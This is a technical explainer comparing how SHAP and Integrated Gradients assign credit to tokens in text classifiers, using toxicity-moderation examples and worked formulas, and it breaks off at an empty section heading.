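# SHAP and Integrated Gradients in text classifiers: how each shares credit among words

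## What do SHAP and Integrated Gradients try to explain, and what is said to divide them?

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) and Integrated Gradients are methods for explaining individual outputs of a machine-learning model. On a text classifier, a program that sorts texts into classes, each method gives every word or piece of a word a number for its part in the decision. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, and *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced Integrated Gradients. The two methods can give quite different numbers for the same text.

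Comment moderation is a good example. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) uses a definition from earlier work, in which a toxic comment is one so rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that it is likely to drive people out of a discussion. To detect such comments, Dhara and Sheth (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, further trained RoBERTa, a widely used language model, on 20,000 reader comments from news sites. It classified about 94% of new comments correctly, but that figure overstates how well it detects toxicity, because most comments are harmless. It caught 196 of the 316 toxic comments in the test set.

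The classifier correctly labelled as toxic a comment that begins "What a more on. Do your damn job!" and goes on to sneer at a man who takes selfies with "naive left-wing progs". "Damn" or "naive" could have tipped the decision. A human reader would probably point to "more on", which is "moron" with a space in it, though neither word is rude on its own.

### From a comment to a score

A language model takes in text as tokens. A token is often a whole word, but a rare word may be split into several. The University of Washington lecture slides *Tokenization* describe a common method, byte-pair encoding. It starts with single characters, finds the pair of neighbours that occurs most often in a large body of text, makes that pair a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches the size the designer wants. Common words end up whole, and the model can still build anything unusual from pieces.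 So "more" and "on" reach the classifier as ordinary tokens that also appear in many harmless comments.

The model then looks up an embedding for each token, a long list of numbers (a vector) that represents it. The model mixes these vectors layer by layer, so that the one for "on" comes to depend on the "more" before it. A small final layer turns the vector of a special marker token, which stands for the whole text, into a score for the class "toxic".

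That score comes in two forms. The raw form is the logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. The sigmoid function turns the logit into a probability between 0 and 1, and the usual rule is to call the text toxic if the probability is above 0.5. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) explain in *Speech and Language Processing* that the sigmoid is nearly a straight line around zero and flattens out towards both ends. Suppose a comment contains three insults, each of which adds 2 to the logit, and that the logit would be 0 without them. As the insults are added back one at a time, the logit rises in equal steps to 2, 4 and 6, but the probability rises from 0.50 to 0.88, then to 0.98, then to just under 1. Whichever insult is added first raises the probability by 38 percentage points, and the last raises it by less than 2. An explanation method can divide up either the logit or the probability,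 so a reader who compares two sets of scores needs to know which quantity each set divides.

### Sharing out the score

An attribution is a signed number for how much one token contributed to the classifier's score. In "he is no fool", "fool" would probably get a positive attribution towards "toxic" and "no" a negative one. Attributions describe the classifier's behaviour, not whether the comment is actually toxic. If a classifier has learned a bias against the word "gay", a good method will correctly give "gay" a high attribution towards "toxic", even in a friendly sentence.

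Sundararajan and colleagues start from the observation that people assign blame by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the cause. The input that represents this absence is called the baseline, and a word's contribution is measured against it. For a picture, the baseline can be a black image. Text has no equally natural blank, since removing a word leaves either a gap or a shorter sentence. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend setting all the embeddings to zero, though they acknowledge that this corresponds to no valid text. Hartmann and colleagues, who used SHAP, replaced each hidden word with a neutral placeholder token. Explaining the score of "Do your damn job!" then means explaining why it differs from the score of a row of placeholders.

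Completeness requires the attributions to add up to exactly this difference. If the comment has a logit of 3 and the baseline has a logit of −2, the attributions must sum to 5. Both methods meet this requirement when computed exactly (Lundberg and Lee call their version local accuracy). It is a useful check on the arithmetic, but it fixes only the total. One method could give "damn" 4 points and all the other tokens 1 point combined, another could give each of twenty tokens a quarter of a point, and both would meet the requirement.

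Credit is hard to share among words because words act together. Hiding either "more" or "on" removes the insult from "What a more on". If either token alone adds nothing to the logit and the pair adds 3, those 3 points are an interaction, the part of a joint effect that is not the sum of the smaller effects. Neither token produces them alone, yet a method that gives one number per token has to assign them to tokens. Negation is a common example. Jurafsky and Martin describe a hand-written rule that counts "love" as a sign of a positive review unless "don't" comes before it. Sundararajan and colleagues state in their conclusion that they have not addressed interactions between inputs. A later extension of SHAP, mentioned in *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025), scores the interaction effects themselves.

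Words that act together are sometimes far apart. In "Nobody who sat through all three council meetings last month could honestly call her a liar", whether "liar" counts as an insult depends on "Nobody", 15 words earlier. This is a long-range dependence, a kind of interaction in which the effect of one token depends on another far away in the text. Many other interactions are between neighbours, as in "more on".

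SHAP and Integrated Gradients share out credit using older methods that Lloyd Shapley, after whom SHAP is named, helped develop. Economists had asked how to split the cost of a joint project, such as a water pipeline built by several towns. One method is to add the towns one at a time, charge each for the cost it adds, and average the charges over every possible order. SHAP treats tokens this way, by hiding some of them and recording the output. Another method is to increase all the towns' demands together from zero and charge each town for its part in the rising cost along the way. Sundararajan and colleagues identify Integrated Gradients with this second method, which Robert Aumann and Shapley published in 1974. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients, the rates at which the score changes as the embeddings change.

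SHAP in its basic form is therefore model-agnostic because it needs only a model's inputs and outputs, while Integrated Gradients is model-specific because it needs the model's gradients. The division is not strict, since Lundberg and Lee also describe faster versions of SHAP for particular types of model.

### The claim and its three parts

Dhara and Sheth ran both methods on their toxicity classifier and gave a common account of how the methods differ. They describe SHAP as sparse and lexical, with most of the credit going to a few revealing words, such as open insults. Integrated Gradients spreads credit over many tokens, which they say makes it more sensitive to context and long-range dependencies.

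Other papers distinguish the methods differently. *Shapley in Context* (2026), on financial language, focuses on the kind of input each method assumes. Integrated Gradients needs inputs that vary smoothly, but words are either present or absent, which suits Shapley values better. *Behind the [MASK]* (2026), on detecting dementia, separates methods that use gradients from those that hide or replace tokens. Neither distinction implies that one method should give more spread-out scores than the other.

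Attribution methods commonly disagree. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 would be perfect agreement). *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (2026) compares the top twenty tokens from five methods on one abstract about tumours. All five lists included "metastatic", but the average overlap between any two works out at roughly ten tokens. One abstract is very little evidence, but it is well established that methods disagree. Dhara and Sheth also claim that the disagreement has a particular direction and a particular cause, and those claims need separate evidence.

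The direction is easy to check because how spread out the scores are depends only on the scores themselves. One can add up their absolute values and find what share of the total belongs to the top few tokens. If two tokens out of twenty account for most of the total, the attribution is sparse, and if it takes ten, it is distributed. This doesn't require running the classifier again, but it does require a fair number of comments. Checking "lexical" also requires counting how often the credit goes to the same kinds of word.

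If Integrated Gradients does spread its scores more widely, the classifier may really be using all those tokens, or the method may be assigning credit to tokens that could be deleted without changing the output. The scores look the same in both cases. Testing faithfulness, meaning whether attributions reflect what the classifier responds to, therefore takes an intervention, either deleting or replacing the tokens and checking the output, or building a classifier whose workings are already known. *Behind the [MASK]* warns against judging faithfulness by whether the highlighted words seem sensible. Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which of two methods is correct usually amounts to asking which set of assumptions one prefers. That seems right about the choice between two rules for splitting a pipeline bill, but whether the output changes when "naive" is deleted is an empirical question,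 and some attributions will predict the answer better than others.

*Explanation Bias is a Product* (Kamp, Bakker and Blok, 2025) shows that attribution scores can follow a pattern even when the text carries no information about the label. Kamp and colleagues trained classifiers on strings of twenty tokens, in one version only full stops and commas, and assigned the labels at random so that there was nothing to learn. The classifiers performed at chance, but the top-scoring token was not random under any of the six attribution methods, which included Integrated Gradients and a version of SHAP. On one of the two types of classifier, Integrated Gradients tended to give the top score to a full stop rather than a comma. These patterns may be partly faithful to the model, since a network trained on noise still computes something, and the paper traces them to the model and its random starting point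 as well as to the method. But the scores would have misled anyone who used them to find tokens that carry information about the label.

How widely an attribution spreads credit is not evidence for or against long-range dependence. A crude classifier might add a point for every rude word and ignore everything else. If a long comment has eight rude words scattered through it, a faithful attribution will spread credit across all eight, but there is no long-range dependence because each word adds its point regardless of the others. In the council meetings example, a method could put nearly all the credit on "Nobody" and "liar", a very sparse result, and still have found the two distant words that matter. Showing that distant words depend on each other requires changing one and checking whether the effect of the other changes. Dhara and Sheth use the phrase "long-range dependencies" without defining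 or measuring it.

If SHAP does miss context, that matters to people who audit moderation systems from outside, because they often can't use Integrated Gradients instead. Hartmann and colleagues audited five commercial moderation services, from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Google's sister company Jigsaw. Outsiders can send such a service a text and get scores back, but they have no access to its weights or gradients, so they can't use Integrated Gradients. The team chose SHAP partly for this reason, and using it took more than a million queries.

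Their findings also show where a bias towards single words would do damage. The SHAP scores pointed to "gay" and "jews" as reasons why OpenAI's service flagged harmless text, and to "lucky" and "health" as reasons why it let hateful text through. The auditors then used SHAP scores as a guide while sorting some two thousand errors by hand. For instance, they classed a neutral sentence in which only the name of a group stood out as a case of bias against identity terms. If SHAP favours single words whatever the classifier does, some of these results would come from the method. Another experiment provides an independent check on the bias against identity terms. The auditors swapped the names of minority groups for those of majority groups in otherwise identical sentences, and for most minorities the minority name brought the higher hate score. No such swap is available for implicit hate speech,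 which works by insinuation and often names no group. It made up between 19% and 28% of the coded misses, depending on the service, and the auditors had little besides SHAP and their own reading to explain them.

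## How does SHAP score the tokens of a text?

SHAP runs the classifier on many versions of a text, each with different tokens masked. It then credits each token for what it adds to the score.

The formula comes from cooperative game theory, and the players here are the *n* tokens of the text. A coalition *S* is the set of tokens left visible in one masked version, and *v*(*S*) is the classifier's score for that version. Lundberg and Lee give token *i* its Shapley value:

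$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

*N* is the set of all tokens and |*S*| is the number of tokens in *S*. The expression in square brackets is the change in score when token *i* is added to *S*, and the sum runs over every coalition that lacks *i*.

If we start with a fully masked text and reveal its tokens one at a time in random order, the fraction in front is the probability that exactly the tokens of *S* appear before token *i*. There are *n*! possible orders. In those that fit, the tokens of *S* come before *i* in any of |*S*|! orders, and the remaining tokens come after it in any of (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! orders. The Shapley value is therefore the average change in score when *i* is revealed, taken over all *n*! orders.

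### Two tokens: "not good"

Suppose a sentiment classifier, for which positive scores mean praise, gives these four scores to the phrase "not good" and its masked versions:

| Visible tokens | Score |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| "good" | +1 |
| "not" | 0 |
| "not" and "good" | −1 |

The two words can be unmasked in two orders. If "not" comes first, the score stays at 0, and "good" then lowers it to −1. If "good" comes first, the score rises to +1, and "not" then lowers it to −1, a change of −2. Averaged over the two orders, "good" gets (−1 + 1)/2 = 0 and "not" gets (0 − 2)/2 = −1. These values add up to −1, the difference between the scores of the full text and the fully masked text.

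The classifier responds to "good" even though the SHAP value of "good" is 0. Hiding the word from the full phrase moves the score from −1 to 0. The SHAP value is 0 because "good" raises the score in one order and lowers it by the same amount in the other, and SHAP averages the two. All the credit therefore goes to one token, even though the negative score comes from the combination. A sparse SHAP explanation can still take context into account, as this one does by measuring "good" both with and without "not".

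### The case for Shapley values

Lundberg and Lee defend this rule with three properties. Local accuracy is their name for completeness. Missingness means that a feature absent from the input gets a score of zero, which is nearly automatic for text because only the tokens in the comment get scores. Consistency means that if a token adds at least as much to the score in a second classifier as in the first, whatever other tokens are visible, its attribution must not be lower in the second. So if retraining makes "damn" add more to the score in every context, its attribution should not fall.

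Building on a 1985 result by Peyton Young, they prove that among methods that explain a score as a sum of one number per feature, only Shapley values have all three properties. The proof takes the rule for hiding features as given, so it doesn't help in choosing one. It also uses no information about the classifier beyond its masked scores. Consistency implies that two classifiers with identical scores on every masked version of a text must get identical attributions. Integrated Gradients also uses the classifier's behaviour between the masked and the visible state, so it can give two such classifiers different attributions. Whether that is a fault depends on whether the behaviour in between matters, which the theorem does not settle.

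Lundberg and Lee, who introduced SHAP, also tested whether people divide credit as it does. In one story, a patient has a sickness score of 5 with either a fever or a cough, but only 2 with both. Whichever symptom comes first adds 5 and the other takes away 3, so each symptom's average over the two orders, its Shapley value, is 1. Thirty people recruited online divided the score in this story, and 52 divided the profit in another, where three men earned money according to the best result any of them achieved. Their answers agreed much better with SHAP than with two rival methods, LIME and DeepLIFT. This is decent support for Shapley values on small examples where people understand the whole model. Nobody understands a text classifier that well, so the experiment provides little evidence about explanations of one.

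### What stands in for a hidden word

Lundberg and Lee's definition of a masked score is more demanding than simply masking some tokens and running the classifier. They define it as a conditional expectation, the average score over all inputs that share the visible features, with likelier inputs counting for more:

$$v(S)=E[f(z)\mid z_S]$$

Here *f* is the classifier and *z*<sub>S</sub> is the set of visible features. With only "good" visible in a two-token text, *v* would be the average score of "very good", "not good", "so good" and every other two-token phrase ending in "good". For a real comment, computing *v* would require filling the gaps with plausible words many times for each coalition and averaging the scores.

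"A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions" proposes two shortcuts for averaging the model's output over possible fillers for the hidden words. One assumes that the features are independent, so the fillers don't have to fit the visible words. The other assumes that the model is linear, so one average input can replace all the fillers. Text software usually simplifies further. The open-source SHAP library replaces each hidden token with the model's own mask token, or with three dots if the model has none. It produces only one version of the text for each coalition, so it doesn't average over fillers.

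In *Positive vs. Negative Sentiment Classification*, a worked example in the SHAP library's documentation, the sentence "I like this movie." gets a logit of 5.16 for the positive class. It gets 0.60 when mask tokens replace "like" and "this", but 4.22 when three dots replace them. The uniqueness theorem applies to both methods, because each provides a score for every combination of masked tokens. But the attributions then describe how the classifier responds to mask tokens or dots, in texts that may be unlike any in its training data. This response can be quite different from its average response to other plausible words.

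### Sampling orders

Even with a single filler, an exact calculation takes too many runs of the classifier to be practical for most texts. Each token is either visible or hidden, so *n* tokens have 2<sup>n</sup> coalitions, and each coalition needs one run. That is 1,048,576 runs for 20 tokens and about 1.6 × 10<sup>60</sup> for the 200 tokens of a long paragraph. Besides Deep SHAP, a faster variant that needs the network's internals, users have three main ways to estimate the values.

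The simplest way to estimate SHAP values follows the definition. It reveals the masked tokens one by one in a random order, records how much each one changes the score, and averages each token's changes over many orders. Lundberg and Lee describe a version that samples separately for each token. Using each order for all the tokens takes fewer evaluations, because one pass through the text then measures every token once. The changes along a pass always add up to the full score minus the fully masked score, so local accuracy holds even after one order. A hundred orders take about 1,900 evaluations for 20 tokens and about 19,900 for 200 tokens.

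The number of orders needed depends on how much a token's effect varies with its context. A token that always adds 2 gets a score of exactly 2 from the first order. In "not good", each order gives "good" either +1 or −1, so the standard error is 0.1 after 100 orders and 0.05 after 400. If a token's effect varies with context but averages zero, sampling will usually give it a small nonzero score, which makes the attribution look a little more spread out than it is.

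### Kernel SHAP

Lundberg and Lee's own estimator, Kernel SHAP, turns the problem into a regression. The existing method LIME masks an input in many random ways and fits a linear model to the scores, so that each visible feature adds a fixed amount. The fit gives some masked versions more weight than others, and LIME's weights rest on rules of thumb. Lundberg and Lee worked out the weights that make the fitted amounts equal the Shapley values:

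$$\pi(S)=\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$$

The binomial coefficient in the denominator is the number of coalitions of that size. For the empty and the full coalition, the denominator is zero and the weight infinite, which forces the fit to match the scores of those two coalitions exactly. Among the rest, coalitions with one token visible or one token hidden get the most weight. A text of 20 tokens has 40 of these among more than a million coalitions, but they carry about 30% of the remaining weight.

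The fit for "not good" can be done by hand. The fully masked text sets the constant to 0. If *a* is the amount for "good" and *b* the amount for "not", the full text requires *a* + *b* = −1. The other two coalitions have equal weight, so the best fit minimises (1 − *a*)² + (0 − *b*)². The solution is *a* = 0 and *b* = −1, the same values as before.

Fitting every coalition would take as much computation as the exact calculation, so Kernel SHAP fits only a sample of them. Lundberg and Lee tested it on two decision trees, one that used all 10 of its input features and one that used 3 out of 100, and repeated each estimate 200 times at each sample size. Kernel SHAP needed fewer evaluations than order sampling to reach similar accuracy. In these tests they used a form of lasso, a regression technique that favours solutions with many zeros, which suits a tree that ignores 97 of its 100 inputs.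 On a text where many tokens each contribute a little, lasso could make the scores look sparser than they are, whereas sampling noise makes them look less sparse.

Short texts avoid most of this. *Explaining Sentiment Analysis*, an example from another open-source library, shapiq, runs Kernel SHAP on the words "I really loved this amazing film" with a budget of 50 evaluations, though covering every coalition would take only 64. "Amazing" gets 0.156, "loved" 0.147 and "really" 0.137, out of a total of 0.472. "Really" expresses no opinion of its own and probably gets most of its score by strengthening its neighbours.

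### The Partition explainer

If a user runs the SHAP library on a text classifier without choosing a method, the library uses the Partition explainer rather than either of these estimators. An older copy of *_explainer.py*, the SHAP file that picks the method, selects it for text, and the sentiment example in the current documentation still runs it by default. The ferret library, which collects explanation methods for text models, also uses it by default, on probabilities instead of logits. A study that reports "SHAP scores" for text may well be reporting the Partition explainer's output.

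The Partition explainer first arranges the tokens in a tree, where neighbouring tokens form small groups and neighbouring groups form larger ones, up to the whole text. It then works from the top down. Take a comment of four tokens, with a first pair A and a second pair B. The explainer treats A and B as two players and gets two new scores, one with only A visible and one with only B visible. It then splits A into its two tokens, calculates their shares once with all of B hidden and once with all of B visible, and averages the results. It does the same for B. It never tests a token of A with just one token of B visible.

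The result is an Owen value, a variant of the Shapley value for players who belong to groups. It averages only over orders in which the members of each group arrive one after another. Owen and Shapley values agree if a classifier adds a fixed amount for each token. They also agree for "not good", which has no smaller groups to keep together.

Shapley values and the scores SHAP computes from a tree of tokens can differ when three or more tokens act together. Suppose a classifier adds 3 points for the insult "piece of work", but only when all three tokens are present. Each token has a Shapley value of 1. If the tree joins "of" and "work" before adding "piece", "piece" comes last in half of the permitted orders and gets 1.5, while "of" and "work" get 0.75 each. A different tree would give the largest score to a different word. SHAP's *Release notes* list a Coalition explainer, added in June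 2025, for groups that depend on the context.

More computation does not remove this difference. SHAP's *Partition explainer*, an older documentation page, says that the library's exact, permutation and Partition methods give the same answer with unlimited evaluations. That is true if all three use the same tree, but that answer is then the Owen value.

In return, the calculation needs far fewer model evaluations. According to SHAP's reference page, the number needed for a full calculation is roughly the square of the number of tokens if the tree is balanced, meaning that each split divides a group about evenly. Counting the steps in SHAP's *_partition.py*, an older copy of the explainer's code, gives about 300 evaluations for 20 tokens and about 29,000 for 200. (A rough formula in the code, *n*(*n* − 1), gives 380 and 39,800.) A lopsided tree that splits off one token at a time would need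 no fewer evaluations than the exact calculation.

| Calculation | 20 tokens | 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Every coalition | 1,048,576 | about 1.6 × 10<sup>60</sup> |
| 100 sampled orders | about 1,900 | about 19,900 |
| Partition explainer, balanced tree, run to the end | about 300 | about 29,000 |
| Partition explainer with a budget of 500 | about 300 | 500 |

The budget of 500 evaluations per text is the default in that older code, and the current reference page gives no figure. In a balanced tree, 500 evaluations are enough for the full calculation on 20 tokens, but they are less than 2% of what 200 tokens need. Raising the budget adds many evaluations for anyone who explains many texts. Even at 500 each, explaining 2,000 comments takes a million queries to a moderation service. In the documentation's sentiment example, explaining 20 reviews of at most 500 characters took two and a half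 minutes with a fairly small classifier running on the user's own computer.

### When the budget runs out

Suppose an eight-token comment contains one insult, somewhere in its second half. The insult adds 4 to the logit and the other tokens add nothing, so the exact attribution is 4 for the insult and 0 for everything else. The explainer first compares the two halves and finds that the first contributes 0 and the second 4. If the budget runs out there, the 4 points stay at the tree's inner node for the second half. The code then divides them in proportion to group size, so each of the four tokens gets 1. Another round of splitting would have given two tokens 2 each, and one more would have given the insult all 4. The scores add up to 4 at every stage, so a completeness check would not reveal the error.

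The explainer uses its evaluations first on the groups with the largest remaining effect, which helps when a text has a single strong trigger. In a balanced tree over 200 tokens, isolating one insult takes roughly 250 to 510 evaluations if nothing else affects the score, so a limit of 500 is enough or nearly enough.

Text with several triggers is harder to explain. Suppose ten insults of equal strength are evenly spaced through the 200 tokens, and again no other token affects the score. After 490 evaluations, the explainer has narrowed each insult down to a group of about six tokens, and the budget is almost gone. About sixty tokens therefore share the credit that should go to ten. The results would probably be worse with a real classifier, because masking almost any token changes its score a little, and these small effects also use up evaluations.

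In a real example from the documentation page for SHAP's *text plot*, a stretch of 82 tokens in a review has a joint score of 1.306, about a quarter of the summed absolute scores of all the stretches. When the library summarises scores by token, it divides a group's score equally among its tokens, so each token here gets 0.016. The stretch mentions both "insightful students" and "pathetic teachers", which may well pull the score in opposite directions. If so, large scores have cancelled inside the group. Cancellation can also make an attribution look sparser, because it lowers the unsplit group's absolute score and so gives other tokens a larger share of the total.

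That run used an option that saves evaluations by splitting each group in only one context, so it is not typical of the default settings. The SHAP text display also merges tokens whose separate effects are small, so a long stretch on the screen does not always mean the budget ran out.

Still, on long texts a small evaluation budget will usually make SHAP look more spread out than the exact values, contrary to its reputation. If a study finds that SHAP is sparser than Integrated Gradients despite a small budget, the true gap may be wider than reported. If it finds SHAP more spread out, the budget is an obvious possible cause. Rerunning a few of the longest texts with several thousand evaluations, and checking whether the credit is concentrated on fewer tokens, would usually show whether the budget affected the result.

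## How does Integrated Gradients score the tokens, and in what sense is it model-specific?

Integrated Gradients uses gradients instead of hiding tokens, so it has no coalitions to sample. One backward pass through a neural network gives the gradients for every token in the text, whether there are 20 or 200.

### Why a single gradient is not enough

The simplest way to turn gradients into attributions is to multiply each input by its gradient. This works in a linear model, where an input of 3 with a coefficient of 2 always adds 6 to the output. Sundararajan and colleagues use a network with a single input to show how it fails elsewhere:

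$$f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$$

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The output therefore rises from 0 at *x* = 0 to 1 at *x* = 1 and then stays at 1. If the baseline is 0 and the input is 2, only *x* can have raised the output from 0 to 1. But the curve is flat at 2, so the gradient there is 0 and *x* gets no credit.

The probabilities of a text classifier have the same problem. In the earlier example, three insults each add 2 to a logit of 0, which gives the comment a 0.998 probability of being toxic. The sigmoid is almost flat there, so multiplying each input by its gradient gives each insult only about 0.005, or 0.015 for all three, although together they raised the probability by almost 0.5. This shortfall grows as the classifier becomes more confident.

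### Adding up gradients along a path

Integrated Gradients avoids the problem by measuring the gradient all the way from the baseline to the input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

*F* is the score, *x* the input, *x*′ the baseline, and *i* the position of one number in the input. As α goes from 0 to 1, all the numbers move together in a straight line from their baseline values to their actual ones. The integral is the average gradient along that line, and the factor in front of it is how far number *i* moves. In the ReLU example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average is 1/2 and the distance is 2, so *x* gets 1, the whole change in the output. Each of the three insults gets about 0.166, a third of the rise in probability.

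Completeness follows from the chain rule. At any point on the path, the score changes at a rate equal to the sum, over all the inputs, of gradient times distance. Adding up this rate over the whole path gives the score at the input minus the score at the baseline. Adding up each input's term separately gives that input's attribution, so the attributions sum to the same difference.

In practice, software replaces the integral with a sum over *m* points:

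$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)\approx(x_i-x_i')\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial F\bigl(x'+\tfrac{k}{m}(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}$$

In the ReLU example, the exact answer is 1, and the approximation gives 0.8 with 5 steps and 0.96 with 25. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the result within 5% of the exact value. They advise users to check that the attributions add up to roughly the difference between the two scores, and to take more steps if they don't.

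*A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that the gap in this check is exactly the total error from replacing the integral with a sum. Errors in individual token scores can still cancel in that total. For example, let *F* = *x*₁²/2 + *x*₂ − *x*₂²/2, with both inputs moving from 0 to 1. Each input should get a score of 0.5. Ten steps give 0.55 and 0.45, which add up to exactly 1, so the gap is zero even though both scores are wrong. A stricter test is to double the number of steps and see whether the individual scores change.

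Some newer variants pass the completeness check with any number of steps. *IG-Lens* (2026), which divides credit among a model's layers instead of its tokens, credits each step with the actual change in output rather than the gradient. These changes add up to the full difference in output even with a single step, so the check can't show whether the path has enough steps, just as it couldn't show whether the Partition explainer had exhausted its budget.

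### Steps and cost

Language models often need more steps than the lower end of that range. Sundararajan and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 steps for a translation system because its output was far from linear. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) tried nine step counts between 100 and 1,500 on four language models. For Falcon, Llama and Mistral, the completeness gap hardly shrank after about 500 steps. Qwen converged more slowly, and the experiments used 1,000 steps for it.

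Developers often choose the number of steps less carefully in software examples. Captum, an open-source library for explaining neural networks, takes 50 steps by default. It spaces and weights them using Gauss–Legendre quadrature, which is more accurate for a given number of steps if the gradient varies smoothly. An example from TextAttack, a library for testing language classifiers, uses only 10 steps on the language model BERT.

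The number of steps needed depends on how the scores will be used. *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (2025) used Integrated Gradients to help detect news texts in which an attacker had swapped words to fool a RoBERTa classifier. The scores' ranking of the swapped words stopped improving after 25 steps. The detector kept improving up to 100 steps, where its F1 score (a combined measure of missed attacks and false alarms) reached 0.839, up from 0.803 at 10 steps. The time per text rose from 0.043 to 0.296 seconds. A rough sum may therefore be enough to find the top few words, but it is less safe for studying how widely the credit spreads, which also depends on the many small scores.

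The number of steps does not grow with the number of tokens, although each step takes longer on a longer text. Each step runs the model forwards once and then does a backward pass, which takes roughly twice as much computation, so 300 steps take about as much as 900 ordinary runs. For 200 tokens, a full Partition calculation takes about 29,000 runs, and a hundred sampled orders take about 19,900. For someone running the model on their own computer, Integrated Gradients usually needs much less computation on long texts than SHAP run to a similar standard.

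### From embeddings to tokens

Seldon's *Integrated gradients for transformers models* explains that the path runs through the word embeddings. It cannot run through texts, because no text lies halfway between a blank and "damn". Each token's embedding moves in a straight line from its baseline vector to its actual vector, at the same pace as all the others. Halfway along, each embedding is the average of those two vectors, which generally matches no token in the vocabulary.

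The formula gives one number for each dimension of each embedding. To get a single score for token *t*, software adds up the numbers for its dimensions:

$$A_t=\sum_j (e_{tj}-e'_{tj})\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\bigl(e'+\alpha(e-e')\bigr)}{\partial e_{tj}}\,d\alpha$$

Here *e*<sub>tj</sub> is dimension *j* of the token's embedding and *e*′<sub>tj</sub> is the same dimension of its baseline. Captum's *IMDB TorchText Interpret* does this for a film-review classifier that represents each token with 100 numbers. "It was a fantastic performance !" has six tokens, so its 600 numbers are reduced to six scores, one per token. With 500 steps, the completeness gaps for six short reviews were all below 0.001.

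Adding up a token's scores across its embedding dimensions preserves completeness, but opposite effects within the token cancel. If some dimensions of "damn" contribute 0.9 in total and others −0.8, the token gets 0.1. Before showing the token scores, the Captum example also divides them all by the same number so that their squares add up to 1. The displayed scores no longer sum to the difference in logits, but each token's share of the total stays the same, so the rescaling doesn't affect how sparse the attribution looks.

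Integrated Gradients can concentrate credit on one or two words, as it does in the text examples that Sundararajan and colleagues chose. In a model that sorts questions by the type of answer they need, the method picked out "how many" and "total number" as signs of a numeric answer. It also showed that the model wrongly treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question. In a translation system, the credit for the German "und" went mostly to "and", and the credit for "morgen" mostly to "morning". These examples are hand-picked, though, and a good translation of "and" should depend mostly on "and" anyway.

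### "Not good" again

The phrase "not good" can be worked through by hand if each word is a single number instead of a vector. Let *g* be 0 when "good" is absent and 1 when it is present, and let *n* do the same for "not". One formula that reproduces the four masked scores from the SHAP example is

$$f(g,n)=g(1-2n)$$

Along the path, *g* and *n* rise together from 0 to 1. The gradient for "good" is 1 − 2*n*, which falls steadily from 1 to −1, so its average is 0. The gradient for "not" is −2*g*, which falls steadily from 0 to −2, so its average is −1. Integrated Gradients therefore gives "good" 0 and "not" −1, as SHAP does.

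Both methods account for context here, and both give all the credit to one word, for similar reasons. In SHAP, "good" raises the score without "not" and lowers it with "not". In Integrated Gradients, "good" raises the score early on the path, while "not" is still weak, and lowers it later.

### What access the method needs

Dhara and Sheth call Integrated Gradients model-specific, a term that describes only what a user needs to run the method. They also say that it picks up signals from across the whole text and is therefore affected by wider contextual interactions. The term itself doesn't imply anything about context or how widely the credit spreads, as the "not good" example shows.

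Integrated Gradients needs the model's gradients and a way to feed the model embeddings that correspond to no text. Seldon's *alibi.explainers.integrated_gradients*, part of the documentation for the Alibi explanation library, therefore classifies the method as "whitebox". Commercial moderation services offer neither. Even with unlimited queries, an outsider could not estimate the gradients by trial and error, because such a service accepts only whole tokens, not intermediate inputs such as the embedding of "damn" scaled by half.

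The model must also have usable gradients. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020) note in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that this rules out ensembles of decision trees, whose output jumps from one value to another. SHAP can explain a toxicity filter built from such trees by masking words and running the filter on the masked text. Anyone who has a neural network's weights can run either method on it, as Dhara and Sheth did with their own RoBERTa classifier.

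### Independence from the network's design

Integrated Gradients needs the model's internals, but its attributions don't depend on how the network is built. Sundararajan and colleagues call this implementation invariance: two networks that give the same output for every possible input must get the same attributions. Gradients have this property because they depend only on how the output responds to the input.

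Their example is a pair of small networks:

$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)-1-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\bigr)$$

$$g=\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\bigr)$$

The two networks, *f* and *g*, subtract the 1 at different stages, but their outputs are always equal. If *x*₁ is at least 1, the stage makes no difference, and if *x*₁ is below 1, both outputs are 0. For the input *x*₁ = 3, *x*₂ = 1 and a baseline of zeros, Integrated Gradients gives *x*₁ a score of 1.5 and *x*₂ a score of −0.5 in both networks. DeepLIFT, an older method that passes differences from a reference input back through the network layer by layer, gives the same scores for *f* but 2 and −1 for *g*. Sundararajan and colleagues object to this difference because training can produce either version by chance, and they argue that this should not change the explanation.

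*MUTEX* (2026), which uses Integrated Gradients to highlight toxic passages in Urdu, says this property means that attributions depend only on input–output behaviour. That is correct only if "input" means every point in embedding space, not just every text. This distinction matters when comparing Integrated Gradients with SHAP.

### Same masked texts, different scores

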